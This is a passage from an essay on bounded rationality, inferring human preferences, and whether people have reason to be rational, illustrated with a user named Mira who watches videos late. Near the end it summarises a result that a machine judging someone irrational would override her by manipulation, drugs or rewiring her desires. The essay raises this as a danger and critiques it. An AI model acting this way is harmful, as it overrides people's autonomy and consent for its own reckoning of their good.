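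*Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* applies this kind of standard. The experimenters made one answer correct more often than the other, and measured how well each participant could see the patterns. From these they calculated how strongly each participant should favour the more likely answer, and compared this with how strongly they did. Participants were further from the best policy when the patterns had lower contrast. The calculation allowed for their difficulty in seeing, so that difficulty alone can't explain the shortfall. By this measure, autistic participants did no worse than the others.

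Researchers can also measure a limit in a different task from the one in which they want to judge people's performance. In *The role of sensory uncertainty in simple contour integration*, participants judged whether lines were aligned. The experimenters estimated the noise in each participant's vision twice, once from this task and once from a task that involved judging heights. Based on the estimate from the alignment task, participants were less accurate than they could have been. The estimate from the height task is easier to defend against the critics, because nobody can adjust it to fit the judgements about alignment.

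Other studies have also found shortfalls. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* re-examines a visual search task on which earlier researchers had found people nearly optimal, and estimates that people fell 18.1% short of the best possible performance on average. The gap was about the same whether uncertainty was large or small, which suggests that the method separated bad decisions from bad eyesight. Yeon and Rahnev (2020) ran four experiments with more than two possible answers for *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, and found that people lost most of their sensory information before they made a decision.

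These results show that researchers who state the limits in advance can find that people fall short, so it is hard to maintain that the approach leads them to call people optimal whatever they do. Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison had reviewed many such failures in 2018 and concluded that researchers should stop asking whether perception is optimal and build detailed models of what people do. That is sensible advice for explaining perception, but judging whether a person made a mistake still requires comparing what she did with the best she could have done.

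A defender of optimality can still argue that the participants' brains couldn't do the calculation any better, so the shortfall was another limit. As with Mira's impatience, the question is then whether the weakness belongs to the machine or to the program it runs.

One way to find out is to teach people. In experiments that Frederick Callaway and colleagues published in 2022, participants planned a route and paid a fee each time they revealed what lay at some point along it. The fee stood in for the mental effort of looking ahead, which nobody can see. Because the experimenters set the fee, a computer could calculate the best way to plan. People's planning resembled this ideal in some respects and fell short in others, and feedback from a computer tutor on how they planned helped them improve.

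If a person plans better after a short lesson, her brain was already able to run the better strategy before it. But she may not have been to blame for planning worse then, because nobody had shown her the strategy and she hadn't had time to discover it.

### When users beat the optimum

Research on user interfaces offers a more mixed test. In 2015, Chen and colleagues published a model of how people search a menu, based on computational rationality. The menu has eight commands in two groups of four related ones. The simulated user can select a command or answer that the one it is looking for isn't there. It gains 10,000 points for a correct answer, loses 10,000 for a wrong one, and loses a point for every millisecond it takes. A computer program finds a strategy by practising on 20 million menus.

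In *Inverse Modeling of Complex Interactive Behavior with ABC*, Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues (2016) rebuilt the model and compared its predictions with the behaviour of 21 people. The original modellers had fixed the length of each look at 400 milliseconds, based on earlier research. With that limit, the model predicted that people would take 1.49 seconds on average, but they took 0.92 seconds.

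Nobody can do better than her limits allow. So unless these people were trading accuracy for speed, or the program had failed to find the best strategy, the modellers had got the limits wrong. A limit fixed in advance can therefore turn out to be false, which answers the objection that such models fit anything. The test is less informative when people do worse than the supposed optimum, because the researcher still has to decide whether they made a mistake or had tighter limits than he thought.

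Kangasrääsiö and colleagues then used a computer to fit the length of a look to the total times. The fitted length was 244 milliseconds, which changed the predicted average to 0.93 seconds. One adjustable number can usually match one average, so this match is weak evidence for the model. When they separated the menus that contained the command from those that didn't, the fitted model greatly overestimated how long people would take to notice that a command was missing.

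They refitted the model to both kinds of menu and added three further features one at a time: first a delay for making a selection, then a chance of remembering the whole menu after one look, and finally a chance of taking in the neighbouring commands through peripheral vision.

| | Seconds, command missing | Seconds, command present | Looks, command missing | Looks, command present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
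| What people did | 0.49 | 0.97 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Refitted model | 1.50 | 0.77 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| With a selection delay | 1.30 | 1.00 | about 6 | about 3 |
| With memory as well | 0.57 | 0.98 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| With side vision as well | 0.64 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Adding memory to the model made by far the biggest difference. The number of looks is better evidence for memory than the times are, because the computer fitted the model only to the times. But the researchers had already examined the eye movements when they decided what to add, and had noticed, for example, that some people gave up on a missing command after a single look. They therefore had some reason to expect the model to match the number of looks better.

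The estimated limits also depended on which other limits were in the model. When the researchers added side vision, the estimated chance of remembering a menu fell from 87% to 69%, so it would have been a mistake to treat the first figure as a measurement of people's memories. The participants saw the same commands repeatedly, so a better way to check whether they relied on memory is to see if they needed more looks the first time they met a menu.

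It was also unclear which strategy was best. Chen and colleagues had reported that their simulated user looked first at the top command and then at the fifth, where the second group begins. Real people often did this too. When Kangasrääsiö and colleagues retrained the model, it settled on different patterns in different runs, and none of the three they show included the jump to the fifth command. They suggest that several strategies may be almost equally good, or that the program got stuck on inferior ones. Either way, it would be rash to tell a user that she had searched in the wrong order.

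### What a wrong limit does to the inferred goal

Many researchers only want to learn what people want, not to judge them. A wrong assumption about people's limits can then cause a different problem, because the researcher may mistake a slip for a preference.

Suppose a woman has two weeks to fill in a tax form and does it on the last evening. The form is equally tedious on any day and finishing early has a slight advantage, so a perfectly rational person would do it on the first evening or not at all. A researcher who assumes that the woman is rational, apart from some random noise, therefore becomes more confident with each evening she delays that she doesn't care about the form. A researcher who allows for impatience like Mira's has no reason to conclude this, since an impatient person can care a great deal about a task and still prefer to start tomorrow.

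The danger is greatest when the researcher thinks people are more careful than they are. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) proved that if a person chooses something worse than the best option, the probability that the model gives to her choice under her true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Many earlier researchers had left β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1.

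Assuming too high a β can make a researcher confident in the wrong answer after only a few observations. Suppose he knows that one of two options is better for the walker by 1 unit, and initially considers each equally likely to be the better one. Her real β is 1, so she takes the worse option 27% of the time. If he watches five choices, there is about a one in eight chance that she takes the worse option in most of them. Suppose she takes it three times. If he assumes a β of 1, he puts the odds that the worse option is the better one at 2.7 to 1. If he assumes a β of 5, he puts them at 148 to 1. He favors the wrong option in both cases, but with a β of 1 he is still unsure enough to keep watching.

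Assuming too low a β is usually safer. If the person never makes a mistake, her true reward function remains among those that fit best whatever β the researcher assumes, and too low a β only leaves him less sure of it than he could be. Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side.

They also tried to measure β. They gave simulated people a known goal, observed how well they pursued it, and then used the resulting β to infer unknown goals. When the people's choices followed the Boltzmann rule, this worked almost as well as knowing the true β, and much better than assuming a β of 1 if the choices were very noisy. It also helped when the people were short-sighted, or paid too much attention to the most intense moments of an experience. It didn't help when they were too optimistic, because the best-fitting β then varied with the goal, so a value measured with one goal was a poor guide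 to how they would pursue another.

This is a problem for the reply that researchers can measure limits separately. A measurement taken in one task is useful in another only if the limit stays the same, and β is more like a summary of everything that makes someone's choices imperfect than a measure of one ability, such as the sharpness of her eyesight. A good fit isn't enough either, because several reward functions may fit equally well. For people who were extremely short-sighted in their choices, the Boltzmann model matched the behaviour closely, but about equally well with every reward function, so the researchers couldn't tell which was the true one.

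The same paper includes a test on seven people, who moved through a grid towards goals the experimenters gave them. They sometimes demonstrated a good route, using controls that slipped, and sometimes just said which of two routes was better. For each goal, the researchers estimated β from the person's behaviour with the other four. This improved inferences from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people found easy and answered nearly perfectly. Seven people is a very small sample, and the method requires them to pursue an assigned goal as carefully as their own. Mira might also struggle to go to bed even if she steers a dot towards blue squares very competently, so a β estimated from the grid may not apply to her bedtime.

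More recent methods are better at inferring limits, but they still have to take something else as given. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulate a traveller in a T-shaped maze. She has to look at an object in a room at the bottom, remember it, and walk to the matching object at one end of the crossbar. At every step, she has some chance of forgetting each sighting of the object. A computer finds the best policy for each chance of forgetting. A traveller with a perfect memory looks once and walks straight to the correct end. One with a 40% chance of forgetting spends longer looking, and one with a 70% chance goes back to check. One who forgets everything immediately skips looking and turns at random.

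An observer who sees only a traveller's moves can work out how forgetful she is. On a scale from 0 to 1, his estimate was off by less than 0.01 on average after 100 steps, though early on he could struggle to tell apart neighbouring values such as 0.4 and 0.6. Zhu and colleagues then used the estimates to run an assistant, which learned to leave travellers with good memories alone, remind moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and tell the most forgetful ones where to go.

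All the travellers were simulated, and they forgot exactly as the observer assumed. He also knew how the maze worked and what the travellers wanted, and his conclusions about their memory depended on knowing what they wanted. A traveller with a perfect memory who only wanted to reach either end quickly would also skip the room at the bottom and turn at random. The observer would conclude that she had no memory, and the assistant would start giving her directions to a place she didn't particularly want to go.

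## Why should anyone follow the resulting standard?

Suppose a researcher has measured Mira's limits, fixed her goal in advance, and found that she would have done better to close the app at 22:00. Mira can still ask why she should care. Even if she ought to have closed it, the app's designer needs a further argument to justify intervening.

### Paying to go round in a circle

The usual argument for being consistent is that inconsistent people can lose money and get nothing for it. Maurice, from Broome's example, prefers Rome to the mountains, home to Rome, and the mountains to home. Suppose he has a ticket for the mountains, and would pay a little over £10 to exchange any of these options for the one he prefers to it. A travel agent makes him three offers:

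1. He can pay £10 to swap the mountains for Rome.
2. He can pay £10 to swap Rome for staying at home.
3. He can pay £10 to swap staying at home for the mountains.

If he accepts them all, he has the ticket he started with and is £30 poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump.

Maurice could escape by thinking ahead. Once he has the Rome ticket, he can see that if he swaps it for staying at home, he will then swap that for the mountains. He prefers Rome to the mountains, so he refuses the second offer. He has paid £10, but he got something he wanted.

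In 2000, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz described a pump that works even on people who think ahead. The agent now makes three offers whatever Maurice does, and each time Maurice can swap what he has for the next option in the circle. He will certainly accept the last offer. Suppose he still has the Rome ticket when the second offer comes. If he refuses, he will later swap Rome for home, and if he accepts, he will later swap home for the mountains. He prefers the mountains to home, so he accepts. The same kind of reasoning leads him to accept the first offer, and he pays £30 for a ticket he already had.

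Maurice can also avoid being money-pumped by never accepting an option he likes less than one he has already turned down, a rule that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take from work by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen. After giving up the mountains for Rome, he can't swap Rome for home, because he prefers the mountains to home. His preferences are still circular, but he stays in Rome, £10 poorer, even if the agent keeps offering trades.

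Thornley and Petersen instead had in mind people who cannot rank some of their options. Someone may be unable to rank a job in law against a job in music, even if the law job comes with a £1,000 bonus. If she swaps the law job with the bonus for the music job, and then the music job for the law job without the bonus, she has lost £1,000. The rule forbids the second swap. This matters because expected utility theory requires people to be able to rank all their options, and Johan Gustafsson (2022), who gives the fullest defence of money-pump arguments, uses such an argument to support that requirement.

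Gustafsson would object to the rule, because he thinks a choice should depend only on what is still possible. On his view, it shouldn't matter to Maurice now that he once had a ticket for the mountains. But people often take the past into account, for example when they keep a promise or stick to a plan, and it doesn't seem foolish of Maurice to remember what he gave up. If it isn't foolish, the pump shows only that he needs either consistent preferences or a good rule for trading. And it gives him a reason to have one of these only if he cares about money and is likely to meet such an agent.

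Mira's impatience also exposes her to a money pump. Suppose the app sells a lock at noon and a key at 22:00, each at a price worth half a unit of enjoyment to her. At noon she prefers sleep by 5 to 3, so she buys the lock. At 22:00 she prefers the videos by 6 to 5, so she buys the key. If she doesn't foresee buying the key, she pays twice a day and watches anyway. She could stop losing money by never buying the key or by never buying the lock, so the loss doesn't give her a reason to go to bed.

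### Is there always a reason to be rational?

Philosophers have asked whether people have reason to be rational even when they gain nothing by it. In *Two Accounts of the Normativity of Rationality*, Way frames the question as whether rationality is normative in the way morality and prudence are, unlike etiquette and freemasonry.

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. Many philosophers think rationality requires people to do what they believe they ought to do, so by this standard Huck is irrational. Niko Kolodny argued in 2005 that we don't always have conclusive reason to meet such standards. If we did, Huck would have had conclusive reason to hand Jim over just because he believed he had. *Why Be Rational?* (2005), a blog post with the same title as Kolodny's article, explains that this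 is absurd because people can be mistaken about what they have reason to do. Philosophers call the problem bootstrapping because the belief would create the reason it is about.

Wanting something bad raises the same problem. Suppose a man wants to ruin his neighbour's bakery, and could do it only by spreading a rumour about rats. That desire alone doesn't seem to give him a reason to spread the rumour. Some followers of Hume would say that it does, but that the baker's interests easily outweigh it. Either way, a researcher who calculated which rumour would best serve the man's reward function wouldn't have shown that he ought to spread it.

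Broome's answer to bootstrapping was that rationality requires Huck either to hand Jim over or to stop believing that he ought to. Huck can comply by changing his mind about slavery, so the requirement doesn't give him a reason to betray Jim.

Kolodny replied that not every requirement offers a choice like this. If Huck notices that he believes he ought to hand Jim over but doesn't intend to, he can reason from the belief to the intention. He can't sensibly reason from his lack of intention to the conclusion that he has no such duty. He has excellent reasons to give up the belief, but they concern Jim and slavery, not the conflict between his attitudes.

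Broome himself became less confident. In a 2007 article, he looked for an argument that we always have reason to do what rationality requires, and found none that satisfied him. Being rational usually helps people to do what they ought to do, but it didn't help Huck. *Are There Reasons to Be Rational?* places Broome close to Kolodny's position, but defends the opposite view. It argues that if we treat reasons as basic, rather than trying to derive them from facts about rationality, we should accept that some of them are reasons to be rational. Even if that is right, such a reason needn't be strong, and Huck's would count for very little against Jim's freedom.

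Kolodny still had to explain why it feels as if we ought to be rational. He answered that when someone believes she has a reason to do something, she has one from her own point of view, and she feels the force of that apparent reason. Bridges argues in *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency* that this explanation fails. Even if it works, it fits the rationality assumption badly. Huck has a belief about what he ought to do, but the woman whose fruit purchases fit no utility function may have no belief about whether she ought to buy apples or pears. If she didn't think she had a reason to buy differently, Kolodny's account doesn't give her even an apparent reason to change.

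Way thinks a better account is that rationality consists in responding to the reasons a person would have if her beliefs were true. In his 2017 book *The Normativity of Rationality*, Benjamin Kiesewetter denies that such reasons can explain why she should always do what rationality requires. *The Normativity of Rationality*, a discussion of the book under the same title, finds this convincing. Kiesewetter also objects to stopping at Kolodny's conclusion, because he thinks it is unclear what a requirement is if nobody needs to have a reason to follow it.

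Kiesewetter and Errol Lord (*The Importance of Being Rational*, 2018) have a more radical answer. They think being rational is responding correctly to the reasons one has. On this view, Huck's mistake is his belief about Jim, because the facts he knew about Jim didn't support it. He made no further mistake by failing to act on it.

This makes it easy to see why anyone should be rational, but it makes the rationality assumption harder for researchers to use. To find out whether Mira was rational at 22:00, they would have to ask whether the facts available to her, such as how tired she would be at work, gave her enough reason to stop. Showing that she maximised a reward function wouldn't be enough, because the function might reward something she has no reason to do.

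The view also has trouble when someone's reasons leave a choice open. Suppose a woman has equally good reasons to spend the weekend in Rome and to stay at home. She intends to go to Rome, knows that she has to book today, and doesn't book. Her reasons allow her both to intend the trip and not to book, since she could just as well stay at home. Yet something has gone wrong. Kiesewetter and Lord could say that deciding on Rome changes her reasons, but that comes close to letting an intention create a reason, which is the problem raised in the bootstrapping argument.

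### Do limits excuse or justify?

People can reject a standard that nobody can meet on the grounds that "ought" implies "can". Standards that allow for limited time and memory avoid this objection. The philosopher Thomas Icard thinks that such limits can also change what someone ought to do. In *Why Be Random?* (2021), he shows that an agent with a finite memory can gain from acting at random.

A puzzle that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997 shows how this can happen. A driver needs to take the second exit from a motorway to get home. The exits look alike, and she can't remember whether she has already passed one. Getting home is worth 4 to her, taking the first exit 0, and missing both exits 1. She gets 0 if she always exits and 1 if she always drives on. But if she drives on with probability 2/3 at each exit, she has a 2/9 chance of getting home and a 4/9 chance of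 missing both, so she gets 1.33 on average.

A driver with a perfect memory would never need to do this. So the forgetful driver has her own rule, the best one she could follow, and isn't just following the ideal rule badly.

David Thorstad defends a related view in his 2024 book *Inquiry under Bounds*. He focuses mainly on how people find things out, and argues that the norms for doing this must account for the time and effort every inquiry takes, which a person could spend on something else.

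A critic may reply that limits only excuse people, so the best privacy settings are still the right ones, and the user who accepted the default got it wrong but isn't to blame. The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished excuses, which admit that the person did something bad, from justifications, which deny it. The user can offer a justification, because reading all the settings would have left her worse off by 7. She seems to have nothing to apologise for. The critic can still call the best settings "right", but only in the sense that the winning lottery ticket is the right one.

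The critic's point fits Mira better. If her impatience is part of the machine, it isn't true that she ought to have closed the app unaided at 22:00. But that only excuses her for watching, and she has no excuse for failing to buy a lock at noon. (Some philosophers reject "ought implies can" because of cases with this shape. A man who has gambled away his rent can't pay it on Friday, but his landlord will say that he ought to.)

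It is often hard to tell whether someone can't do something or just won't. In a 1986 article, Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagined Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and could write the review on time, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off. Jackson and Pargetter think he ought to decline, but others think he ought to accept and write the review, since he can. Likewise, if Mira could have closed the app but was never going to, advisers will disagree about whether she should buy a lock or use some willpower. A theorist who counts every predictable weakness as a limit will find very few mistakes, but counting none leads to advice that people don't follow.

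### Which Mira should the designer listen to?

If there is a fact about whether Mira would be better off stopping at 22:00, the designer has to find it out. Economists and computer scientists disagree about how to do that.

B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) try to keep their standard close to what people choose. In their framework, one option is better for Mira than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the time of day and however someone presents the choice. At noon she chooses sleep, but at 22:00 she chooses videos, so by this standard neither is better for her.

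The framework does sometimes determine which choice is better for her. Let T measure how bad the tiredness is for her, and keep the enjoyment at 6. At noon she compares 3 with T/2, and at 22:00 she compares 6 with T/2. If T is more than 12, she chooses sleep both times, so stopping is better for her. If T is less than 6, she chooses videos both times, so watching is better. The framework gives no answer only when T is between 6 and 12, and her T is 10.

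Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to leave out some choices, for example if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. But Mira understood hers at 22:00. To get an answer, the designer would have to decide that choices made late in the evening don't count, and he can't infer that from her choices. Even when the framework gives an answer, it relies on the value judgement that people's choices deserve deference.

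Other economists would correct Mira's choices before relying on them. They assume that she has underlying preferences, that her impatience distorts them, and that they can work out what she would choose without it. A patient Mira would compare 6 with 10, so they would call the extra hour a mistake. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) call this preference purification. They object that it assumes an inner rational agent trapped by a person's psychology, and that psychologists have found no evidence of such an agent.

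They imagine a customer in a cafeteria who takes cake if it is at the front of the counter and fruit if the fruit is there. Even if he reasoned perfectly and knew all there is to know about cake, he might still want it more when he sees it first. If so, removing his errors of reasoning wouldn't reveal a consistent preference between the two. The purifier would have to say that being swayed by the display is an error. In Mira's case, the purifier has to say that giving half as much weight to tomorrow is an error. Many people would agree, but they would be making a judgement about how someone ought to treat her own future.

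*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) makes this kind of judgement openly. Its model divides a user into an impulsive "system 1" and a thoughtful "system 2". If an item on a platform appeals to system 1, which happens with probability p, she goes on to the next item. Otherwise system 2 decides whether she continues. After each item, system 2 wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, and each uses up time she could have spent elsewhere.

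Suppose each item is worth 1.2 to system 2 until it has had enough, and her time is worth 1 per item. With q = 0.9, she wants ten items on average and gains 0.2 from each. System 1 then keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and she loses 1 on each.

| | p | q | Items per visit | Value to system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original app | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 1 |
| Harder to put down | 0.6 | 0.9 | 11.5 | 0.5 |
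| Harder still | 0.75 | 0.9 | 13, if she opened it | −1 |
| More worth watching | 0.5 | 0.95 | 21 | 3 |

A designer who measures only the length of visits would welcome both the second version and the last, although one makes her worse off and the other better off. The third would surprise him, because she quits. System 2 decides whether to open the app, and it predicts that the visit won't be worth it. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that this can happen even on a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest finish the crisps and kindly refills the bowl.

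If system 1 kept Mira watching until 23:00, the extra hour was bad for her by this standard. But we can't show from the model that system 2's preferences are the ones that matter. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a person could be said to have two inconsistent sets of preferences, and they choose to treat the thoughtful self's as her actual ones. That choice is reasonable when the temptation is crisps. It is less reasonable for a woman who plans to read reports every evening and keeps giving in to the temptation to play with her children, or for Huck, whose considered view was worse than his impulse.

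The designer could instead ask Mira in advance. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) uses a theory by Gul and Pesendorfer in which a person first chooses a menu and later, under temptation, chooses something from it. Someone who is never tempted has no reason to remove options from a menu. So if Mira prefers a menu with only sleep to one with sleep and videos, she expects the videos to tempt her.

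Milli proves that a researcher who ignores temptation can't recover what people want before they are tempted, but that a researcher can recover it by asking them to compare menus of options. This method assumes that people foresee their temptations correctly. It also takes for granted that the researcher should be looking for what people want before they are tempted.

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) makes a more sweeping proposal. It argues that designers of AI systems should rely less on behaviour and start from explicit axioms, because people are better at stating rational axioms than at following them. That may be true of axioms such as "don't let your preferences form a circle". But Mira could satisfy that one by watching until dawn every night, so the designer would still need an axiom about what is good for her.

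The designer doesn't have permission to act on an answer just because it is correct. A surgeon may know that an operation would be best for a patient and still need her consent. If Mira asked for the lock at noon, the designer has a kind of consent from her, though she may try to withdraw it at 22:00.

### What a machine gains by overriding someone

Armstrong and Mindermann describe in an appendix what could happen if a machine judged someone irrational and nothing else restrained it. The machine can leave her alone or override her by replacing her policy with one that maximises a reward function of the machine's choosing. Overriding ranges from manipulative adverts to drugs and coercive brain surgery.

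If the machine models Mira as impatient but valuing sleep, it calculates that leaving her alone is worth −4 to her and making her close the app is worth 0, so it overrides her. The same is true of anyone who isn't fully rational, because the machine calculates that their own policy earns less than the best one, which it can make them follow. Other researchers had argued that a robot serving people well shouldn't blindly obey them when they are irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann call their result the darker side of that argument, because such a robot would "take control away from an irrational human".

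The machine might override even a perfectly rational person. Suppose the best life she can have is worth 20 points. The machine could make her want only for a certain light to stay on, which is so easy to arrange that she would get 100. By her present standards, a life spent looking after the light would be worth 19. If the machine assigns a 5% probability to her new wishes being the ones that count after the change, the expected value of overriding her is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 19 = 23.05, compared with 20 for leaving her alone.

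Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding by its results. A machine overrides someone's reward function if it puts her in a situation where her policy scores poorly on that function. Oddly, this means a machine also overrides Mira if it could make her perfectly rational but doesn't. They admit that their framework doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

One could try to repair this by counting interference as a loss of, say, 5 points. The machine would then leave Mira alone, since −5 is worse than −4. But it would step in as soon as the videos left her 6 points worse off. Most people think they are entitled to decide their own bedtime, and don't think they lose this right whenever they are about to make a large enough mistake.

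The machine's reasoning also depends on which decomposition it uses. If Mira is rational and likes watching until 23:00, closing the app takes away something she wanted, and none of her choices can prove this to a machine that already classifies her as impatient.

### Looking for the norm somewhere else

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that maximising expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for being rational. It isn't necessary because someone who can't rank law against music may be reasonable, and can follow a rule that protects her from money pumps. Maximising can also be impractical, and they cite a proof that, for a large class of utility functions, nobody could work out in a reasonable amount of time choices that satisfy the axioms. It isn't sufficient because the theory covers how to pursue what people prefer but not what is worth preferring.

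They therefore think designers of AI systems should look to standards that suit a system's social role and that the people it affects could agree on. A good assistant, for example, helps someone choosing between two careers to make an informed choice, without pretending to know which is better for her. It respects her values when they conflict with a passing request, and it refuses to harm other people for her.

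This makes the designer's job easier. Users and makers of video apps might agree that an app should respect a lock its user has set and shouldn't queue another video after the time she chose. The designer could follow that standard without deciding which of Mira's preferences are the real ones. But the standard is for him, and it doesn't tell Mira whether to set the lock.

The hardest problem for this view is that people may not agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that designers can often use the norms people would agree on if they negotiated. But what people would agree on depends on how informed, patient and fair-minded we imagine them to be. Mira would accept strict locks if she negotiated at noon, but not at 22:00. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues appeal to agreement between suitably placed "rational actors", so they still need some account of what makes a negotiator rational, and it can't be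 that she maximises expected utility. They could say that she responds to reasons, as Kiesewetter and Lord would, but then much of the authority comes from the reasons, not the agreement.

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) treat rationality as one social norm among many. They suggest that people act by answering the question "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?", much as a language model completes a text. Some communities teach and enforce the procedure of listing the options, working out their consequences and picking the option with the highest expected value. An economist who ignores this procedure has her article rejected, and a manager who ignores it may get into trouble with his boss.

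Their best example is a study of Hadza bow makers in Tanzania. The bows are good enough to provide most of the meat the Hadza eat, but expert makers didn't know some of the design's trade-offs. Many explained their choices by saying that this was the Hadza way. An observer could model them as solving an engineering problem, although they seem to be following a tradition.

Leibo and colleagues claim that their theory is simpler than rational choice theory because it needs no utility function, but this is doubtful. Their theory starts with people who have already absorbed a whole culture. If researchers can assume anything they like about what those people absorbed, they can explain any behaviour, much as they could by freely choosing a reward function.

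The theory is also a poor guide to what anyone ought to do. It counts a behaviour as normative if a community regularly rewards it or punishes people for departing from it. Lyra's hat rule would qualify if the children in the treehouse jeered at anyone without a hat. Someone might wear a hat to avoid the jeering, but then her reason comes from weighing the consequences rather than from the rule.

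A community's approval also can't make a bow work. Suppose the elders taught everyone to make bows from a wood that snaps, and people mocked anyone who tried another. Using that wood would count as appropriate, but the hunters would catch too little and go hungry. Leibo and colleagues accept that success can help to keep a norm going. But the hungry hunters have a reason to change the wood even if everyone they know would punish them for it.
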